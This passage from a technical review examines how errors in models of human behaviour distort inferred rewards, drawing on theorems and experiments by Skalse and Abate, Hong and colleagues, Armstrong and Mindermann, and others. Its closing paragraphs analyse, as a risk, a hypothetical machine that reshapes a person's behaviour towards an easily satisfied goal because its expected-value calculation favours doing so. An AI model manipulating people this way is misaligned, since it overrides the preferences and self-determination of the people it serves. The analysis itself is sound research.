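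For Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, they prove that the guarantee holds exactly when people behave as the model would predict for someone with a slightly different reward function. A wrong β passes this test, because it only rescales the rewards. (As an earlier section explained, it does matter when a learner combines several sources.)

Few other errors in the model leave the inferred preferences correct. The table gives the results from Skalse and Abate's longer treatment, which uses two standards. The weaker one only requires the inferred reward to have the right optimal policies, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies correctly.

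| Model assumed | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely and no action is impossible | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model still works when a person is careful in some situations and careless in others, as long as the best action is always their most likely one. But short-sightedness and many of the other biases in earlier sections can break this condition by making a worse action the most likely one.

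The optimality model does badly because an optimal person reveals only which actions are best. If someone always picks soup, a learner can't infer whether they prefer salad or pie, even if its model is correct.

### Small changes in observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that even if a model's predictions are always close to what people do, the inferred reward can be almost the exact opposite of the true one. This is true however small the allowed difference between predicted and actual behaviour. The result applies to any continuous model, meaning one in which a small enough change in reward causes only a small change in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy are both continuous.

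When a person is almost indifferent between two options, a small error in the model can reverse the inferred preference. If soup is worth 0.01 more to them than salad and β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that they choose soup 50.25% of the time. If salad is worth 0.01 more, it predicts 49.75%. A person who slightly prefers soup but chooses it half a percentage point less often than the model predicts can therefore look like someone who prefers salad.

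Skalse and Abate show that setting a minimum size to exclude reward functions this close to zero is not enough. A large reward function can still consist almost entirely of shaping, which does not affect behaviour, with a tiny remainder that does.

This result is often less serious than it sounds. Giving salad to someone who barely prefers soup does them little harm, but the STARC distance for this error is the largest possible because it rescales both reward functions to the same length. The harm is greater if the even split comes from someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly, and a learner that sees only choices can't distinguish these two people.

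### Errors in the discount factor

The results about discounting are more surprising. Potential shaping only cancels at the discount factor it was designed for. Suppose the learner assumes $\gamma_1$ but the person really discounts at $\gamma_2$. Adding $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the inferred reward changes none of the learner's predictions, so no data can rule it out. But we can split it into two parts:

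$$\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma_2\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

At the true discount factor $\gamma_2$, the part in brackets still cancels, but the last term remains and acts as a real reward for reaching $s'$. Because Φ can be as large as we like, this term can outweigh everything the person cares about, even if $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are nearly equal.

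A person can have a biscuit worth 1 now or wait one step for a meal worth 2. Their discount factor is 0.8, so waiting is worth 1.6 to them and they tend to wait. The learner knows what the biscuit is worth but assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it looks for reward functions that make waiting worth 1.6 with that factor.

| Reward function | Cost of waiting | Value of the meal | Waiting is worth, at γ = 0.9 | Waiting is worth, at γ = 0.8 |
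|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Inferred, version A | 0 | 1.78 | 1.6 | 1.42 |
| Inferred, version B | 18 | 21.78 | 1.6 | −0.58 |

Versions A and B fit the person's behaviour equally well. In version B, the person hates waiting but loves the meal. A machine that uses version B to plan for this person at their real discount factor will give them the biscuit, which they like less.

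Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, none of the standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all. Planning with a different discount factor afterwards doesn't restore the guarantee. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so some error in the assumed factor is almost certain.

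However, the smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the inferred reward has to be to cause a wrong choice. In the example, the machine chooses wrongly only if it values the meal at more than 6. If the person's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.8, the threshold would be 78. A learner that favours moderate rewards would therefore be somewhat protected, but the theorem doesn't account for this. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

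### Errors about what actions do

The same thing happens when the learner is wrong about what a person expects their actions to do. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the floor may be slippery. On a firm floor, a step to the right always goes right, but on a slippery one it is equally likely to go right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. The rewards below are one way to fill in their example.

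| Movement | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. A person who believes the floor is slippery will therefore act the same way whichever function describes them. On a firm floor, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

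If this person has reward function 2 and the learner assumes they know the floor is firm, the learner will see them heading right and infer the opposite of what they want. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed dynamics, even about one action in one state, removes the guarantee of a distance below 0.5. As with discounting, smaller errors mislead the learner this badly only when the rewards are stranger. If the floor in this example caused a slip only 1% of the time, the diagonal moves to the right would have to be worth 199 instead of 2.

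These problems can arise even when the behaviour model is correct. Skalse and Abate show in their longer treatment that a reward function learned with a correct model can be the opposite of the true one when it is used in an environment with different dynamics, because the learner had no evidence about the features that matter there. A wrong assumption about γ or the dynamics has a similar effect, because the learner interprets behaviour from one environment as if it came from another.

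### The case for optimism

Hong and colleagues ask whether the error in the model limits the error in the inferred reward. They describe the reward function by a list of parameters θ and measure its error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by its predicted probability.

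For any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, we can construct a person who is as close to the assumed model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether they want a high or a low one. The person wants low numbers but overvalues a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. They therefore pick 1, and the learner wrongly infers that they want high numbers.

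If that interval is a trillionth of the range, they land in it less than once in a thousand tries, so their behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. Yet each number in the interval is more likely than any number outside it, so the observation counts as typical in a technical sense. Hong and colleagues consider this case unrealistic, because the person's bias has to be at exactly the points the learner happened to observe.

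Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, the log-probability of each action must follow a curve with a single peak, and the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. They then prove that, on average over sets of observations,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2D}{c}$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the inferred parameters and $\theta^*$ the true ones.

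With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the person's behaviour. At the true parameters, the loss is at most $D$ above that minimum, because $D$ is the extra average loss from using the model's probabilities there instead of the person's real ones. Strong log-concavity means that moving a distance $d$ away from the minimum raises the loss by at least $cd^2/2$. So $cd^2/2$ can't exceed $D$, and $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2D/c}$. This argument requires only the assumed model to be log-concave, which designers can check without knowing how people really behave. Hong and colleagues require it of the person's behaviour as well.

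Suppose soup is worth 1.10 more than salad. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 then predicts that the person will choose soup 75% of the time, but they actually choose it 80% of the time. The learner infers a difference of 1.39, which is wrong by 0.29. Here $D$ is 0.007. If the learner considers differences of up to 3, $c$ is 0.045 and the formula gives a maximum error of 0.56. The guarantee weakens quickly as the range grows, because choices become nearly certain at large differences and the curve flattens. Extending the range from 3 to 10 raises $2/c$ from 44 to 44,000.

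Hong and colleagues also work out what the formula implies for short-sighted people. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

$$D \le \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the assumed discount factor and $\gamma^*$ the person's. A similar formula covers false beliefs about the dynamics. Both shrink to zero with the size of the error, which is the opposite of what Skalse and Abate found. In practice, though, they promise very little. With five actions, rewards of at most 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula says only that $D$ is at most 500. A model that gave every action the person takes a probability of just 1% would have a $D$ of no more than 4.6.

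### Why the theorems disagree

Both sets of theorems can be true because they answer different questions.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues (positive result) |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Every possible true reward function | The average over sets of observations, for one true reward function |
| Error in the reward | STARC distance | Squared distance between parameters |
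| Reward functions that fit equally well | The learner may settle on any of them | Ruled out by assumption |
| Shape of the model | Almost no restrictions | Strongly log-concave |

Skalse and Abate object to the last three choices on the right. Reward functions with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite order, as with the nearly indifferent diner. Most real problems have many reward functions that fit the data equally well. And Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity holds.

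Hong and colleagues anticipated much of this. They call their uniqueness assumption "rather strong" and recommend that future work use better measures of distance. They explain that they compared parameters instead of performance because some new environment can always magnify a small error in the reward, which is close to what Skalse and Abate later proved about new dynamics. They also show how log-concavity can fail. Suppose going up gives access to two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another direction leads to a prize worth 6. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises again as θ increases. They warn that anyone who relies on their formula when the condition fails could infer a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

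The weakest part of Hong and colleagues' case is their main defence, that uniqueness is a separate issue from misspecification. Version B of the biscuit example is dangerous because it fits as well as version A. Strong log-concavity also excludes such pairs, because if shaping can change the parameters without changing behaviour, the curve is flat in that direction and $c$ is zero. Their assumption therefore excludes the mechanism behind the discounting and dynamics theorems.

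A weakness of Skalse and Abate's analysis is that the learner may settle on any reward function that fits, however bizarre. They acknowledge that the analysis is worst-case and outline a more probabilistic version. If the true reward very probably belongs to a set of plausible functions, and the learner picks only from that set, then a guarantee for the set holds with the same high probability. They have only preliminary results for this case.

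The most useful question for a designer is therefore how much freedom the learner has in choosing a reward. If the reward has only a few unknown weights on well-chosen features, the learner may be unable to add shaping terms, and the optimistic result is more relevant. If a neural network can assign any reward to any transition, the pessimistic results apply much more directly. Later writers haven't always kept this distinction. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both the optimistic and the pessimistic work as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle".

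### Reducing the ambiguity

If indistinguishable reward functions cause much of the trouble, more varied evidence should help. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which an expert demonstrates a task, for example by changing the friction of an object a robot has to move. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to remove the ambiguity. The learner first tries every available set in turn, then repeatedly picks the one it expects to be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

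The resulting reward provably works across all the available dynamics, with a loss that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The main proofs assume an expert who follows maximal causal entropy with a known level of randomness. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

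That result is much less pessimistic than Skalse and Abate's, but it depends on a narrower set of reward functions. Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. In Skalse and Abate's setting, the reward can also depend on the next state, so potential shaping has no effect on behaviour under any dynamics. Varying the dynamics alone can't reveal this shaping, so an error in the discount factor would remain dangerous.

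The effect of a wrong model also depends on the type of feedback. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that can't fully observe the behaviour people compare and fills the gaps using an imperfect model of the environment. The paper assumes people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend on the actual behaviour, so the learner's mistakes affect only how it describes that behaviour. Given a bound on those mistakes, the paper derives a bound on the reward error they add to the usual error from having few answers. The theorem about dynamics is consistent with this result because it concerns demonstrations, where a person's beliefs about the environment shape what they do.

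### Tests with small errors

Hong and colleagues tested their prediction on three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. A simulated person could head for a goal past squares of lava, or stop at a closer waypoint worth 1. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner was given every part of the reward except the value of the goal, which was 3. It had 64 candidate values between 1 and 4, and it modelled the person as noisily optimal.

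In one set of tests, the person underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction, so they took more risks to reach the goal. In another, they discounted the future too heavily and tended to settle for the waypoint. As the bias grew from zero, both the model's error and the reward error increased gradually. A small divergence between the model and the person never produced a large error in the inferred value of the goal. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did, because the same bias changed behaviour more in some grids than in others.

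The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander where the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Each dataset had 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

For a test with human data, the researchers recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model mixed the imitation program with a near-optimal pilot. As the imitation program's share increased, the error in the inferred landing position fell, with no sudden jumps.

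These tests support the claim that ordinary biases are much less harmful than the worst case, but only for a very restricted learner. Each task had a single unknown number, so the learner could not wrongly infer a hatred of waiting or large shaping rewards. The human test is also less demanding than it seems, because it improved the model particularly smoothly, by blending in more and more of the right answer. A researcher who replaces one theory of behaviour with another may fix some errors and introduce new ones.

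### Tests with large errors

Chan and colleagues measured how much ignoring a bias altogether harms reward inference, using simulated people with the biases described earlier. The learner observed up to 30 steps of behaviour in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and had to identify the true reward function among 64 candidates. In one condition the learner was given the person's bias, and in another it assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

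The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases, the learner gave the true reward function a lower final probability than the 1 in 64 it had started with. The wrong model also made inference much worse in a driving simulation.

A person who plans only a few steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because a larger one further away is beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, so it concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much to them as the larger one, or more.

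Part of the damage probably comes from the choice of β. Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and is two steps away, the other is worth 4 and is six steps away, and γ is 0.99. If we treat the decision as a single choice and set β to 1, the probability of heading for the nearby reward is about 6% under the true rewards. If β is 10, the probability is about one in a trillion, so seeing the person do this once almost rules out the true rewards. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, showed that fitting β to the person can remove much of the harm from short-sightedness, though not from optimism. Chan and colleagues' comparison therefore shows the danger of being confident in a wrong model, and may overstate the harm from using a more cautious one.

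They also found that a model doesn't have to be exact to be useful. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner also beat the Boltzmann one when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, assuming a low discount factor when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead, or the reverse.

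This is consistent with the theorem that any error in the discount factor can be ruinous, because the theorem relies on extreme reward functions that neither Chan and colleagues' learner nor Hong and colleagues' learner could choose. Chan and colleagues' learner chose from 64 moderate reward functions, in which only three states carried any reward and each of those rewards had four possible values. None of these experiments tested how often a learner with a much more flexible reward function would settle on an extreme one.

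## Can the behaviour model be learned instead of assumed?

All the behaviour models described so far assume a theory of how people choose, and confidently assuming a wrong theory can do more harm than the bias it leaves out. An alternative is to learn the behaviour model from data, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both, however much of it the learner sees.

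They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Take someone who values a meal at 2 and a biscuit at 1, but always eats whatever is in front of them. Each of these pairs produces exactly that behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Eats whatever is there | Meal 2, biscuit 1 |
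| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as above | Meal −2, biscuit −1 |
| Follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |

The planner in the third row would behave the same way under any reward function, so its behaviour can't rule any of them out. More data can't help, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Varying the environment can reduce other kinds of ambiguity, but not this one.

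Whatever policy a machine follows under this much ignorance, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the best policy earns $B$ under some reward function, the worst earns $W$, and the machine's policy earns $V$. The machine's regret is $B - V$ under that reward function and $V - W$ under its negative. These add up to $B - W$, the largest regret possible under either function, so one of them must be at least half of that.

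### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy and takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of the last three pairs in the table, so those three are about as simple as a pair can be. The second pair differs from the first only by two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

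This part is proven, as long as the programming language can express those few steps briefly. That a sensible pair is *more* complex than the silly ones is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how much a sensible planner has to contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to get all such details right, whereas the silly pairs imply that people never make mistakes or make equally bad ones at every step. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes contradict their own earlier judgement, so picking one sensible pair seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

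These arguments are weaker than the proof. If brains produce actions by something like planning towards goals, a sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. The "fixed list of actions" would then be short only because the program that writes it contains the sensible pair. A similar argument would count against simple laws of physics, since "whatever happened, happened" fits every observation too.

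Even so, the reversed signs remain a problem. A double negative in a theory of physics is harmless because it doesn't change the predictions, but a reward learner takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it. If the sign is reversed, the learner will minimise the true reward.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising complexity only in the reward function favours the reward of 0 for everything, and penalising it only in the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the last three pairs in the table, but a learner could still use one silly pair in some situations and another in the rest.

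Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which it can't get from observing behaviour. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of them, since they often agree about each other's motives.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Suppose Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could check its code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. If Alice is human, we would first have to work out what the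 signals in her brain represent.

### Learning the planner from known goals

A student starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, not that they wanted to be late. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn errors like this without being given a list of possible biases.

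Shah and colleagues' planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function, repeats an approximate Bellman update ten times, and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network until its policies match the person's if the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards instead if the network is known. To get round the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar maps, and then tried two further assumptions.

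In one version, the program was given the person's rewards on 7,000 maps. It learned the person's planner from those maps and used it to infer the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards but assumed the person was nearly rational. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps.

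The people were simulated. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, planned only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how likely an action was to have its usual result. Each type came in a version with random slips and a version without. The score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earns when it pursues the inferred rewards. These are averages over the six types of person:

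| Learner | People without slips | People with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from a near-rational start | 87% | 86% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

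Learning the planner was the safest choice for someone who didn't know what kind of person they were modelling. The program learned almost nothing useful from scratch, so the starting point was essential, as the impossibility result would suggest.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. The table supports this for people without slips, where the exact planner scored 96% without any model of their biases. For people with slips, the exact planner did much worse than the learned ones. The experiment didn't include an exact planner that allowed for slips, which would have been a fairer comparison. Shah and colleagues expected better neural planners to make the approach more practical, and in the meantime recommended combining learning with what psychologists already know about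 biases.

The assumption that real people use the same planner on every map is also strong, since they may have special habits for each kind of task. To get the known rewards, experimenters can give people a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did to learn what players believed about a game's physics, but people may plan differently for goals of their own.

### Fitting one model to millions of choices

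Psychologists have recorded far more human choices than any single experiment on reward learning could collect. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into text to create Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then created Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the experiment's instructions and the person's earlier choices.

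The table gives each model's average loss on people's choices, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with an extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

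Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% (a geometric mean) to the choices that new people made in familiar experiments, compared with 57% for the specialised models, which included prospect theory. It did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also reproduced differences between people. In a task that some people solve by planning ahead and others by repeating what has worked before, simulated runs of Centaur showed both strategies and mixtures of them.

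Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and report that its internal activity matched human brain activity more closely after fine-tuning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about the model. Reproducing people's choices does not show that a model makes them for the same reasons.

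Centaur maps situations to choices, so it is a policy, and no part of it is labelled as the planner or the reward. Even a perfect Centaur would give a reward learner only the human's policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes the learner has.

Shah and colleagues' results show how far apart prediction and reward inference can be. They also tested how well each learner predicted people's actions after the walls on a map had moved. These are the results for a perfect planner:

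| Learner | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the maximum reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network and rewards learned together, from scratch | 72% | 3% |
| Network and rewards learned together, from a near-rational start | 64% | 89% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 26% | 98% |

The ranking by prediction is almost the reverse of the ranking by reward. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers the prediction scores and may make the exact planner look worse than it is. The learner that started from scratch found a combination of planner and reward that reproduced the person's behaviour, but the reward was useless without that particular planner. Laidlaw and Dragan similarly warn that IRL with a very flexible reward function amounts to imitation and loses its advantage of needing little data.

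A model like Centaur could still help, because the instructions in many experiments tell people how to earn points, which in effect states the reward. A learner could use Centaur as a behaviour model by giving it several descriptions of a task, each with a different reward, and infer the reward that makes the person's real choices most probable. This would work only if people pursue their own wants much as they pursue points in a laboratory. The model's errors would also have to be similar under each candidate reward, and training it to predict choices doesn't ensure this, as Milli and Dragan's example of two models showed.

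### Models that differ between people and change over time

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* argues that no universal model is adequate, because the way people give feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge. A doctor may examine an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using an assistant on their phone. People also get tired, lose interest, and learn what the system responds to.

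The paper lists 18 research questions for psychologists, computer scientists and others, but doesn't propose its own model. The questions include which personality traits affect feedback and how a system can detect that a person's behaviour has changed. The paper describes the B-Pref benchmark as a promising step. B-Pref's simulated raters make mistakes, skip some comparisons and give too much weight to what they saw last, but they aren't based on human data or the psychological literature about biases.

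Researchers have since built some of the parts. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) provides a configurable interface for learning from many types of human feedback, which should make such differences easier to study. Other methods each relax one assumption and keep the rest. A separate β for each person makes a model slightly personal, Horter and colleagues' separate β for each answer makes it contextual, and the models of people who are still discovering their tastes are dynamic.

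There is good reason to go slowly, because every new freedom in the model gives the learner another way to explain the same behaviour. Suppose someone watches thrillers in January and westerns in June. If the model can change over time, the learner could explain this as a change of taste, as growing carelessness, or as the person finding out that they never liked thrillers much. Without stronger assumptions or more kinds of evidence, more realistic models therefore bring back the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. The arguments for personal and changing models are convincing criticisms of the standard model, but they don't show that a learner could fit such models.

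### Changing the people instead

If a model doesn't fit people's behaviour, it may be possible to change the behaviour instead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge clips either by partial return (the points earned in the clip) or by regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best ones). They used the delivery van game, in which people learn the rewards and then compare clips.

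Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. This is possible only if the designers already know the reward, so it mainly tests how far people can be influenced. Others learned to calculate one of these values and practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12. One group judged clips from a different game, about a spaceship, after this training. For another group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

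The table shows how often people's answers agreed with each rule, first for a control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | About 40 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| A different question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

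Training and wording clearly influenced people's answers, but moved them much further towards partial return than towards regret. One reason is that the control groups' answers already agreed with regret more often, which is further evidence for the regret model in this game. Tiredness may also explain why training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. People who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate than people who had learned partial return, and felt less able to work out the number.

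The figures for training probably overstate the effect of training alone, because the trained groups also answered a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far. In another test, where tunnels moved the van to random places, the researchers tried two questions, and neither brought people significantly closer to the model it was meant to encourage.

More predictable answers usually led to better rewards. Rewards learned from the influenced groups' answers produced near-optimal driving more often in most of the experimental comparisons. But training people to use partial return made the learned rewards worse. Comparisons of partial return can't determine the zero point of the rewards, so a learner can't recover it from the answers of people who follow that rule faithfully. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons between clips that reached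 the destination early and clips that didn't. The model therefore has to allow a learner to recover the reward, in addition to matching how people answer.

The researchers intend to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. Their experiments can't show whether they succeeded, because they taught every participant the same reward. Participants who trained in the original game rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Ratings averaged 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so the partial return group often gave answers it didn't fully endorse.

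That isn't necessarily a problem. Reporting which clip has the higher score is a measurement, and a learner that knows this can use it even if the person would rather see the other clip. But this works best when there is a score to report, and people who compare chatbot answers have none. If their instructions define "better", their choices may reflect the values of whoever wrote the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

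The risk is greater when the machine itself influences the person. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can change a person's behaviour and isn't certain which behaviour shows what the person wants. Suppose leaving the person alone is worth 10. Making them pursue some goal that is very easy to satisfy would be worth 100 if the new behaviour showed what they really wanted, and 9.5 if it didn't. Even if the machine gives the first case a probability of only 1%, changing the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine will do it.

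Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves that reward function badly. This definition distinguishes an informative advert from a manipulative one, but only for someone who already knows the person's reward function. Under it, a machine also overrides a person's reward function if it fails to make them perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet include self-determination.
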